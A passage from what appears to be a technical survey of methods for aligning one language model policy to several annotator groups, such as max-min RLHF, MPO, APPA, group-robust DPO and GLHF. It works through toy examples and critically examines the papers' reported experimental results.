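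People with unusual views also pay the highest charges. In the illustration, the truthful dissenter pays 0.036 and each of the other two pays 0.009, so a method meant to protect minorities would charge them more for taking part. The guarantee covers only an annotator acting alone, so members of a group who coordinate their reports may still gain from exaggerating.

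## Training one policy to protect the worst-off group

To protect the worst-off group, a developer with a reward function for every group can train a policy to maximise the lowest group reward. This is harder than maximising a single reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, because which group has the lowest reward may change as the policy changes. Most methods deal with this by treating training as a game.

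### A game between a policy and an adversary

One player in the game picks the policy $\pi$. The other, the adversary, picks a weight $w_k$ for each group, with the weights non-negative and summing to one. The first player wants a high weighted reward and the adversary wants a low one:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_w \; \sum_k w_k\, J_k(\pi)$$

The adversary's best response to any fixed policy is to put all the weight on the group with the lowest reward, so this is equivalent to maximizing the minimum reward across groups.

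The players are at equilibrium when neither can gain by changing only their own choice. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) cites von Neumann's theorem that such a game has an equilibrium if the payoff is linear in each player's choice and the choices come from closed, bounded sets. The KL penalty makes the payoff nonlinear, so *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses Maurice Sion's later generalisation of the theorem. Under either theorem, the order of play doesn't matter, so the developer can search for the equilibrium weights first.

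In the earlier example, group 1 values responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 4, 3 and 0, and group 2 values them at 0, 1 and 2. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium weights are 1/4 for group 1 and 3/4 for group 2. At these weights $b$ and $c$ are both worth 1.5, and $a$ is worth 1. The policy has to randomise between $b$ and $c$. If it always gave $b$, the adversary would move all the weight to group 2, which gets only 1, and if it always gave $c$, the adversary would move all the weight to group 1, which gets 0. Giving $b$ and $c$ half the time each yields an average of 1.5 for both groups, so the weighted value is 1.5 whatever weights the adversary chooses.

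The weights alone don't determine this policy, since always giving $c$ also scores 1.5 at weights of 1/4 and 3/4. A KL penalty removes the ambiguity, because each set of weights then has exactly one best policy:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium weights are about 0.09 and 0.91. The policy gives $a$ 13% of the time, $b$ 30% and $c$ 57%, and each group gets 1.43.

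### Switching groups or shifting weight gradually

One way to look for the equilibrium is to find the worst-off group, train for that group alone, and repeat. Another is to start with equal weights, multiply each by $e^{-\eta J_k}$ after every round, and rescale them to sum to one. Groups with low rewards gain weight, and a larger $\eta$ makes this faster. For the example, the table shows the lower of the two groups' rewards with $\eta = 0.5$ if the policy trains fully in every round.

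| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train only for the worst-off group | 1.09 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Shift weights gradually | 0.73 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.35 |

Switching training to whichever group is worst off never settles on one policy, because training for group 2 makes group 1 the worst off, and training for group 1 reverses this. Choosing between the two policies at random would give the worse-off group an average reward of only 0.93. With gradual reweighting, the worse-off group's reward approaches 1.43, although a large enough $\eta$ would make the reweighting overshoot too.

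Switching does less harm if the policy moves only a little each time. *Robust No-Regret Learning in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) considers a player who learns gradually against an adversary that always picks the worst case. It proves that after a number of rounds of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the average of the player's choices is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, but it does not guarantee this for the last choice.

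When both players move gradually, the standard guarantee also concerns averages. Each player's shortfall is how much less it earned in total than the best single choice would have earned in hindsight. (Papers on online learning call this regret, but it is not the group regret defined earlier.) *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that after $T$ rounds, the gap between the averaged choices and equilibrium is at most the sum of the two shortfalls divided by $T$. Under multiplicative reweighting with a suitable step size, the adversary's shortfall grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, so its contribution to the gap shrinks to zero as $T$ increases.

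This requires a payoff that is concave in whatever the policy player adjusts, and the payoff is not concave in the parameters of a neural network. The paper therefore treats the bound as a design principle for language models. Developers also usually deploy the last policy instead of an average, and the last policy may still be circling the equilibrium. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that ordinary policy-gradient methods can oscillate in games like this one, and describes a method that prevents the oscillation by pulling the players towards a fixed policy. The KL penalty probably has a similar steadying effect.

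### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues use the switching approach with small steps. After fitting the reward functions, their algorithm repeats this loop:

1. Estimate every group's average reward under the current policy.
2. Select the group with the lowest.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward minus the KL penalty.

The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves at each step. This makes large swings unlikely, but the algorithm returns the last policy, which the averaging guarantee doesn't cover.

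The GPT-2 experiment was an easy test of the max-min training loop, which produced film reviews that were both positive and short. The majority's preferences came from a sentiment classifier, and the minority's were based on length. Each group cared little about the other's criterion, so neither had to give up much. The experiment shows that the loop can find a policy that suits both groups when one exists.

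The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with opposing instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's standard, preferred each policy's answers to those of the untrained model.

| | Elementary | PhD | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50% | 60.00% | 54.50% | 56.00% | 57.78% | 55.56% |
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 56.00% | 51.97% | 53.73% | 54.00% | 55.85% | 52.62% |
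| One reward, groups 10:1 | 55.11% | 45.08% | 53.96% | 45.98% | 56.00% | 45.00% |

The fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, because MaxMin-RLHF's reward functions came from groups of equal size. Chakraborty and colleagues report no max-min policy trained on a 10:1 mixture. MaxMin-RLHF raises the lower win rate of each pair by an average of 10.5 points over the 10:1 baseline but by only 3.1 points over the 1:1 baseline, so most of the apparent advantage comes from balanced data. Separate reward models also become less accurate when a minority supplies few labels, as the previous sections explained.

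Even the 3.1-point gain is uncertain, because with 50 test prompts the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points. MaxMin-RLHF beats the 1:1 baseline in all six columns, which is some evidence of a real gain, but the columns are not independent because they share prompts and each pair shares a policy.

GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the answers, so the experiment tests whether GPT-4 favours answers from a policy trained on GPT-4's own choices. Something other than the stated standards seems to have affected its judgements. If friendliness and unfriendliness were exact opposites, a policy's win rates on the two would add up to 100%, but MaxMin-RLHF's add up to 113%. The policy may have written better answers in general.

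### Min-max regret from policies alone

Chidambaram and colleagues start from the group policies that EM-DPO produces, and minimise the largest regret. Substituting DPO's formula for the reward into the definition of regret gives

$$R_k(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_k^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_k^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

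The first average is over responses from the group's own policy, and the second is over responses from the shared policy. For example, Ana's best policy at $\beta = 1$ gives the religious reply 73% of the time. If the shared policy gives it half the time, the first average is 0.111 and the second is −0.120, so her regret is 0.231. Subtracting her average rewards under the two policies gives the same answer, $1.731 - 1.5 = 0.231$.

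The adversary's weights then follow a multiplicative rule, with a plus sign because high regret is bad:

$$w_k^{t+1} \;\propto\; w_k^t\, e^{\eta R_k(\pi_t)}$$

At every step of the full algorithm, the shared policy generates new responses, all $K$ group policies score them, and a gradient step updates the shared policy to reduce the weighted regret and the KL penalty. This uses a lot of computing time and memory.

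Chidambaram and colleagues tested the lightweight version, which replaces that gradient step with DPO on the original preference labels. It multiplies annotator $i$'s labels by $\sum_k w_k \gamma_{ik}$, where $\gamma_{ik}$ is the annotator's estimated probability of belonging to group $k$. After a few batches it recalculates the regrets and updates the weights.

Weighted DPO is a rough approximation. It averages the groups' choice probabilities instead of their rewards, so strong preferences count for too little, as they do in pooled training. A group's influence also depends on $w_k$ times its size, so a group with 15% of annotators needs more than twice the weight of one with 35% to have equal influence.

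When the weights are equal, every annotator's multiplier is $1/K$, and the lightweight version is ordinary DPO. It may have stayed close to ordinary DPO in the experiments, which used $\eta = 0.01$ and 20 weight updates. If the updates used regrets on the scale of the published results, a group whose regret exceeded another's by 3.5 in every round would end with only twice the other's weight. The printed algorithm also leaves out the previous weight $w_k^t$, and this omission would keep the two groups' weights within 4% of each other.

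| Regret | Lightweight min-max | Ordinary DPO | Random choice of group policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, group 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| Survey, group 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Survey, group 3 | 1.73 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
| Survey, group 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personality, group 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.98 |
| Personality, group 2 | 3.44 | 4.14 | 6.26 |
| Personality, group 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.44 |
| Personality, group 4 | 1.74 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

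On the survey data, the largest regret is 46% lower than with ordinary DPO. On the personality data, it is only 17% lower, and group 4's regret rises slightly. The largest regret on the personality data is 45% lower than when a group policy is chosen at random. Chidambaram and colleagues describe their method as "almost halving" regret on this data compared with both baselines, but that is accurate only for the random choice.

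Some of the improvement over ordinary DPO may come from longer training. Twenty rounds of 250 batches, at 32 pairs per batch, add up to 160,000 pairs, or more than three passes through the 48,000 survey pairs. The settings for EM-DPO list a single pass. If ordinary DPO also had only one, the comparison mixes the effect of reweighting with that of extra training.

The regrets are also relative to the inferred groups' policies. The personality data came from three types of user, but EM-DPO fitted four groups, and its policies predicted the choices of two of the types only 58% of the time. Low regret against such a policy doesn't mean the corresponding people are well served.

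A third version trains no new policy. It picks one of the $K$ group policies at random for each reply and adjusts only the probabilities of picking them. The regrets form a small table, and the developer can solve the resulting game with little compute by using "optimistic" updates, which extrapolate from each player's last two moves. *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses updates of this kind for max-min reward. But a random choice between policies can't give a compromise response often if none of the policies does. In the three-response example without a KL penalty, the group policies always give $a$ or always give $c$. The best mixture leaves both groups with a regret of 1.33, but always giving $b$ would leave each with 1.

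### MPO: multiplying finished policies

MPO also starts from finished policies, but it multiplies their probabilities instead of picking between them. The formula for $\pi_w$ above makes this possible. Each group's best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_k/\beta}$, so the best policy for a given set of weights is

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)} \prod_k \pi_k^*(y \mid x)^{w_k}$$

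where $Z_w(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A product favours responses that every group finds tolerable. With $\beta = 1$ and equal weights in the three-response example, it gives the compromise $b$ 42% of the time, compared with 26% for a random choice between the two policies.

Wang and colleagues then choose the weights that minimise the average of $\log Z_w(x)$. These are the weights at which the group policies overlap least. Their algorithm samples responses from the reference policy, estimates how $\log Z_w$ changes with each weight, and applies a multiplicative update. They prove that the error in this objective shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, apart from a bias that shrinks as they sample more responses per prompt. For Ana and Ben, the weights are about 0.53 and 0.47, and the policy gives the religious reply 40% of the time.

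Wang and colleagues present MPO as an alternative to MaxMin-RLHF that needs less computation, but it uses a different fairness standard. They first shift each group's reward function so that the maximum of reward minus the KL penalty is zero on every prompt, which turns max-min reward into a form of min-max regret.

The MPO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a separate policy trained for each of three criteria: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table shows each combined policy's lowest win rate against the reference model across these criteria, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reward Soups averages the models' parameters equally.

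| | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |

MPO has the highest minimum across criteria in both settings, although at $\beta = 0.1$ every method loses to the untrained model on its worst criterion. MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made reward models, while MPO's policies came from DPO on preference data, so their results are not directly comparable. The experiments also used criteria with labelled data rather than groups of people, and Wang and colleagues leave unobserved preferences to future work.

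MPO reduces training, but the final system needs more memory to run because it has to hold all the policies at once. Nobody can calculate $Z_w(x)$ over every possible text, so a practical system would have to combine the policies' probabilities one word fragment at a time, which only approximates the formula.

### APPA: weights with a memory

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) keeps reinforcement learning but replaces the switch with weights based on each group's history. The setting is federated, meaning each group keeps its own data. A central server sends the policy's answers to the groups, and each group returns only its rewards.

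The server keeps a running score $h_g$ for each group, made up of 80% of the old score and 20% of the latest average reward. The group's weight $\alpha_g$ is then proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. Two groups with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 get weights of 73% and 27%, whereas switching would give the first group everything. The combined reward for an answer is

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

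unless the groups' rewards are already almost equal, in which case the server uses a plain average.

This formula resembles the family of rules that Park and colleagues proposed, but those rules protect the worst-off group only when the exponent is negative, and APPA's exponents are positive. With two equally weighted groups, rewards of 1 and 0 score 0.28, while rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. The formula itself therefore slightly favours unequal rewards, so any protection for the worst-off group has to come from the changing weights.

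Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on survey questions, with countries or US demographic groups as the known groups. The policy estimated what share of a group would choose each answer in one task and ranked the answers in the other. The table gives the worst-off group's alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match. The "Before" scores are for the model after supervised training on the most common answers.

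| | Before | Average reward | Minimum reward | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, shares, Gemma 2B | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Countries, shares, Llama 3B | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| Countries, shares, Qwen 0.6B | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking, Gemma 2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries, ranking, Llama 3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries, ranking, Qwen 0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
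| US groups, ranking, Gemma 2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking, Llama 3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US groups, ranking, Qwen 0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

APPA beats direct minimum aggregation in all six country settings. On US groups' answer shares, APPA also does better for Gemma (0.842 against 0.828) and Llama (0.841 against 0.811). In the US ranking task, minimum aggregation does better for Llama and Qwen. For Gemma and Qwen, the worst-off group did slightly better on this task before reinforcement learning than after any of the three methods.

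The paper's reported gain of "up to 28%" is relative to averaging, which scored 0.359 on the Gemma ranking task, while APPA scored 0.461. The Gemma model scored 0.434 before any of this training, so APPA improved on it by about 6%.

The max-min policy is the one with the highest possible lowest group average, so where APPA's lowest group average is higher, training with minimum aggregation must have failed to find that policy. Minimum aggregation uses one group's reward at a time, which discards most of the available information and probably makes learning noisier. If the minimum was taken separately for each answer, as in Park and colleagues' rule, training also optimized something other than the lowest group average.

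The scores measure agreement with a model's predictions of each group's opinions. That model also supplied the training rewards, so a policy could score well for a group it serves poorly if the model predicts that group's opinions badly. A forerunner of the paper, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), tested adaptive weights on one model and one survey dataset, and notes that groups may agree more readily on its questions than on others. Neither paper tests conversation or other open-ended writing.

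### Projection towards several groups' targets

Groups may agree on what counts as harmless or funny but disagree about how much each matters. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, represent a policy by its average reward on each objective, such as harmlessness or humor, and give each group a target set of the combinations it would accept. One group might require a weighted average of these rewards to be above some level, and another might require each reward to be above a minimum. The policy should get as close as possible to the combinations that all the groups accept, an aim they call consensus.

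The algorithm finds the nearest point in that region and weights each objective by how far the policy falls short of it. Suppose the target is at least 1 on both harmlessness and humour, and the policy scores 0.4 and 0.8. The shortfalls are 0.6 and 0.2, so the next round gives harmlessness 75% of the weight and humour 25%. Each round is an ordinary weighted-reward problem, which the practical version solves by multiplying already trained policies together, as in MPO. This version ran for seven rounds and used 100 samples to estimate the average rewards.

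In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and two groups, projection came closer to the targets than a variant of max-min training in 7 of 10 comparisons. In the five comparisons on harmlessness and helpfulness, the distances are almost identical to those in an earlier test with only one of the groups, so the second group's demands hardly mattered. In the five on harmlessness and humour, projection came closer in three. The max-min variant was also trained on a different objective from the one used to score it, because it took the minimum for each response before averaging.

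In a simpler test with a single group that wanted no objective to score poorly, projection had the higher minimum for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135), but max-min training had the higher minimum for harmlessness and humour (1.146 against 1.097). Projection's main advantage is that a group can change its target without anyone retraining a model. But the developer has to set the target levels, which brings back the problem of choosing a zero for each reward.

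### How errors reach the final policy

If every group's estimated average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every policy, the policy with the highest estimated minimum across groups has a true minimum within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. This accuracy is difficult to maintain for every policy, because training moves the policy towards responses that score well, including those whose rewards the model overestimates. The adversary concentrates this optimization on one or two reward functions, which are likely to be the least accurate if the worst-off group is small. Xiong and Singh's error bound similarly depends on the objective that the preference data cover worst.

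Putting people in the wrong group may affect the policy less than it affects the developer's estimate of each group's regret. Suppose 20% of the annotators in Ana's inferred group are really like Ben, and 20% of those in Ben's are really like Ana. At $\beta = 1$, ignoring the KL penalty, the policy that minimizes the larger of the two groups' regrets would give the religious reply 34% of the time instead of 32%. The mixing makes both groups' preferences look weaker than they are, so the developer would calculate a regret of 0.12 for each group, when the true regrets are 0.39 for Ana and 0.45 for Ben.

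A spurious group can do more damage under max-min reward than under min-max regret. Suppose careless annotators form their own cluster, with a flat reward function that is lower than every other group's. MaxMin-RLHF's loop would select this cluster at every step. No response can raise the cluster's reward, so only the KL penalty would affect training, and it would pull the policy back to the reference. Under min-max regret, the cluster would get little weight because its regret is zero whatever the policy does.

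Neither standard protects a group that the clustering missed. If there are nine users like Ana for every one like Ben and the algorithm puts them all in one cluster, the adversary can't weight users like Ben separately, so they get the same policy as under pooled training.

None of these experiments varies how many annotators are in the wrong group and then measures what the true groups receive. Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering had no errors, Chidambaram and colleagues measured regret for the inferred groups, and the other methods assumed the groups or criteria were known. A developer could test the effect of wrong assignments by simulating users with known preferences, corrupting some of the group assignments, and scoring the final policy with the original reward functions.

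## Robust training and separate policies when groups are known

When a dataset records each annotator's group, the developer can skip the clustering step and avoid its errors. The developer can then give extra weight to the group that the policy fits worst, or give different groups different replies. Both options depend on how the developer measures whether a group is badly served.

### Minimising the highest group loss

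Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise the highest average loss across recorded groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_w \sum_g w_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is group $g$'s average loss. As in the max-min game, the weights $w_g$ are non-negative and sum to one, and the worst choice of weights puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The method is called robust because it doesn't rely on the mix of groups staying the same. If the average loss is at most 0.6 for every group, it is at most 0.6 for any mixture of them.

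Group DRO existed before it was applied to preferences. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a paper on financial question answering, it greatly improves worst-group accuracy while slightly lowering average accuracy, and it stops models from learning spurious correlations that the developer has specified in advance.

A common variation subtracts a penalty for uneven weights, so that one group can't dominate training. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such a penalty with an adjustable strength $\nu$. If the penalty is the KL divergence from equal weights, each group's weight is proportional to $e^{L_g/\nu}$. Two groups with losses of 0.7 and 0.5 then get weights of 88% and 12% at $\nu = 0.1$, but 55% and 45% at $\nu = 1$. The paper studies a model with a single neuron, and even there it guarantees a loss only within a constant factor of the best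 possible, so guarantees for whole language models are much further off.

### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh and colleagues apply group DRO to preference data in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They use the DPO loss for $L_g$, and they add the group's name or description to every prompt. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a preference pair from the pooled data. It comes from group $g$ with probability $N_g/N$, where $N_g$ is the number of pairs from that group and $N$ is the total.
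2. Multiply $w_g$ by $e^{a\,\ell\, N/N_g}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on this pair and $a$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the pair's loss, multiplied by $w_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. A group that supplies 5% of the pairs appears in one step out of 20, but each of its pairs counts 20 times as much. A group's weight therefore depends on its accumulated average loss, not on how many labels it has.

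The paper calls this method GRPO, but that abbreviation is much better known as the name of an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, in which a "group" is a batch of responses to one prompt. I'll call the method "group-robust DPO" instead.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps, the highest group loss is within order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the best possible. The theorem requires a loss that is convex in the trained parameters, with bounded values and slopes. Those conditions hold when the developer trains only the model's final layer, but not when training changes the whole network. The number of steps in the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the data, so a 1% minority requires ten times as many steps as a 10% minority. As with the max-min methods, the guarantee covers the average of the parameters over all steps,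 but the algorithm returns the parameters from the last step.

They first tested the method on 300 simulated comparisons from two groups. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size did almost as well as the robust method. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, this weighting had no effect, and the robust method had a lower worst-group loss. They acknowledge that the method offers little when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

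The larger test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national surveys also used in the EM-DPO experiments. Ramesh and colleagues gave Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, prompts containing a request for the opinion of people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China or Japan, followed by a survey question and its options. The winning response was the country's most popular answer, and the losing one was another option picked at random. They replaced the DPO loss with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a squared loss that trains the gap between the two responses' log-ratios towards a fixed value. DPO can push that gap towards infinity when each pair has only one recorded winner.

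Over five runs, the robust version had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO, and the countries' losses were closer together. It shifted weight to the two countries on which the model did worst before preference training. These results are encouraging, but the test sets were only a tenth of each country's data, about 31 questions for China and about 71 for Japan.

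The design also removes most of the disagreement within countries, because a question that splits a country 51 to 49 produces the same winning answer as one that splits it 95 to 5. Real annotators from one country would contradict each other, which is a problem for any method based on the worst loss.

### A high loss can come from noisy answers

Even a perfect model of Ana's choices has a positive loss, because she picks the religious reply 73% of the time and nobody can predict the exceptions. Her lowest possible average loss is 0.58. Ben is more consistent, so his is 0.37. If the policy fits both of them perfectly, Ana still has the higher loss, so group-robust DPO keeps shifting weight to her even though her loss can't go any lower.

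If we add a third group whose members answer at random, that group's loss can't fall below $\log 2$, or 0.693. An untrained policy has that loss on every group, because all its log-ratios are zero. It therefore already minimises the worst-group loss, so learning about Ana or Ben can't improve the objective. In practice the algorithm would still learn something, since the weights start equal. But with a step size of 0.01, the random group's weight would be about 27 times Ben's after 1,000 steps, even if the policy fitted Ben perfectly throughout.

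Worst-group loss is therefore a poor substitute for worst-group reward. A group's loss can be high because the policy serves the group badly, but also because its members choose carelessly, have only weak preferences, or disagree with each other.

The two standards differ even when every label is reliable. Suppose Ana and Ben must share one policy that doesn't know who is typing. If the policy's implied reward gap in favour of the religious reply is $d$, a group that picks that reply with probability $p$ has a loss of

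$$\log(1+e^d) - p\,d$$

At $d = 0$ the loss is 0.693 for everybody. Raising $d$ increases Ben's loss and lowering it increases Ana's, so the highest loss is smallest at zero. When any two groups disagree about which of two replies is better, minimising the worst-group loss on that pair alone leaves the policy as it was before training, however strongly either group feels.

One fix is to subtract each group's lowest possible loss before comparing groups. For Ana and Ben, minimising the larger *excess* loss gives the religious reply 41% of the time, close to the 40% that puts them equally far below their own best penalised rewards. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) argues more generally that, with noisy labels and several groups, the worst-case distance from the best predictor is a better target than the worst-case loss. However, estimating each group's lowest possible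 loss requires fitting a separate model to that group's labels, and the estimate will be unreliable for a small group.

In one version of Ramesh and colleagues' simulations, the two standards gave conflicting results. The groups had opposite tastes, and the policy couldn't tell them apart. Robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a larger worst-group reward error, meaning the responses it ranked first were worse for the group it served least well. They attribute this to overfitting. Robust DPO did best on reward error in the same setting, so the mismatch isn't inevitable.

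More elaborate robust objectives don't remove the ambiguity. *TPO* (2026) guards against changes in the mix of groups and in the prompts and labels within each group, but it still controls a preference loss. A simpler precaution is the trade-off in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, which minimises a weighted sum of the average loss and the worst-group loss, guaranteeing that every group keeps some influence. The paper leaves open how to set the balance.

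### What changes when the prompt names the group

Group-robust DPO puts the group in the prompt, so its policy can give Ana and Ben different replies to the same message. If the network is flexible enough, it can learn Ana's best policy for prompts labelled with her group and Ben's for prompts labelled with his. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the policy that is best for each group separately also maximises the lowest penalised reward across groups.

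An unrestricted policy doesn't have to trade one group off against another. Trade-offs arise only because the groups share the network's parameters and because training time and data are limited. The group weights determine which group the model learns about first or in most detail. Weighting is useful when a model has learned much less about Egypt than about Japan, but finding one reply that both Egyptians and Japanese can accept is a different problem.

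The survey experiment fits this description. A question about what people in Nigeria think has a correct answer, and answering it correctly doesn't make the answer about China worse. A developer who wants a single policy for everybody has to leave the group out of the prompt, and then the worst-group loss leads to the stalemate between Ana and Ben described above.

The best policy for the worst-group objective also isn't unique. Once the highest group loss is as low as possible, reducing the other groups' losses doesn't improve the objective. Brodkey and colleagues point out that the policy may then fit those groups much worse than it could. Their method tries to fix this by giving every group its own guarantee.

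### One policy for overlapping groups

Training a separate policy for each group works when everyone belongs to exactly one group. But a 50-year-old woman who knows little about coffee belongs to the over-45s, to women and to non-experts. If those groups' policies recommend different coffees, she can receive only one of them.

The developer could instead train a policy for every combination of memberships. Five overlapping groups allow up to 32 combinations, and ten allow 1,024, so most combinations would have very little data. Groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), which Brodkey and colleagues proposed in October 2026, avoids splitting the data this way by learning one policy whose replies depend on all of a user's memberships.

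GLHF deals with one prompt and a fixed list of $m$ responses. The developer names the groups in advance. Each of $T$ training users reveals their memberships and compares one pair of responses. The algorithm keeps a "specialist" for each group, which consists of a probability for every response and a weight. For each user, it does the following:

1. Mix the specialists of the user's groups, according to their weights, to get the current policy for that user.
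2. Draw one response from this policy and another at random from the rest, and ask the user to choose.
3. For each of the user's groups, move the specialist's probabilities towards the winner and away from the loser.
4. Raise the weights of specialists that favoured the winner more than the current policy did, and lower the others.

The final policy is the average of the policies from all $T$ rounds. A new user only has to supply their memberships.

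#### From pairwise wins to welfare

The guarantee uses a quantity called *exploitability*, which compares the policy with a challenger that draws its responses for everyone in group $k$ from one fixed set of probabilities. The policy's exploitability on that group is the challenger's chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing, averaged over the group's members, for the strongest challenger within the permitted KL distance of the reference policy. If a permitted challenger that always gives response $b$ would beat the policy 60% to 40% among women, the policy's exploitability on women is at least 0.2.

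Brodkey and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the exploitability on every group at once is at most

$$\varepsilon_k = 8\sqrt{\frac{R\,H}{T\,\eta_k}} + 8\,\frac{R\,H}{T\,\eta_k}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the group's share of users, and $R = m-1$. With $K$ groups, $H$ is the sum of the KL limit and terms that grow with the logarithm of $K/\delta$ and, even more slowly, with $T$. Adding groups therefore makes little difference unless they are small. If the developer picks both responses at random, $R$ rises to $m(m-1)/2$, which for 100 responses is 4,950 instead of 99.

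To turn this into a statement about welfare, the proof applies the inequality behind Nash learning's distortion bound to each group separately. Let $W_k(\pi)$ be the average utility of group $k$'s members, and $W_k^*$ the highest average that any fixed set of probabilities within the KL limit could give them. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with reliability $\beta_c$, then

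$$W_k(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{W_k^*}{D} - \frac{2\,\varepsilon_k}{\beta_c}$$

where $D$ is the population distortion bound, or 2.53 at $\beta_c = 5$. Suppose the best fixed choice would give a group 0.6 and $\varepsilon_k$ is 0.1. The group is then sure of at least 0.20. With unlimited data, the bound for each group approaches the one that Nash learning achieves only for the population as a whole.

A factor of 2.53 is still a large loss, but the guarantee is much better for groups whose members agree. Let the *residual* be the difference between what members would get from their individual favourites and what the group's best fixed choice gives them. With unlimited data, a group loses at most $D-1$ times its residual relative to that fixed choice. If favourites would give members 0.80 on average and the best fixed choice gives 0.75, the group is guaranteed at least 0.67, for a distortion of 1.11.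 It is therefore better to define groups by what people want than by an available demographic category.

A group's average can still hide poor results for some of its members. Brodkey and colleagues describe three equally common kinds of user, all of whom value response $A$ at 1 and $B$ at 0. The first group contains kinds 1 and 2, and the second contains kinds 2 and 3. A policy that gives $A$ only to kind 2 has a distortion of 2 on both groups, but its distortion for the whole population is 3 because two thirds of users get a response they value at 0. Adding the whole population as a group gives it its own guarantee, and any other combination that matters can be added too, but the guarantee is weak for a group with a small share $\eta_k$.

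The other weakness is how much data the formula needs to give a useful limit. The coffee experiment below had about 3,000 training users, 14% of them over 45. At 95% confidence, the formula limits exploitability on that group to 2.55, which is uninformative because exploitability can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 1.35 million comparisons. The theorem describes how the method improves with data, but it doesn't explain the experimental results.

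#### Coffee ratings and generated answers

Brodkey and colleagues ran their main test on data from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated the same four coffees from 1 to 5. They treated the ratings as utilities, with the lowest rating worth 0, and simulated one comparison per person. The analysis included 3,369 people in six overlapping groups: everyone, people over 45, women, people with low to middling coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

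A second test used ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which played 16 personas and scored six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average over runs of worst-group distortion, the highest distortion of any group in a run.

| | Coffee | Generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with only one group, everybody | 1.25 | 1.35 |
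| Untrained, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF clearly beats Nash learning, and the group information seems to be responsible, since the third row uses the same algorithm without it. But on coffee, serving a random cup beats both methods that ignore groups. Learning what the population likes moved the policy towards coffees that over-45s, women and non-experts liked less. GLHF reduced worst-group distortion by only 0.04 compared with the random cup. Choosing at random did much worse in the second test, partly because two of the six answers were deliberately wrong.

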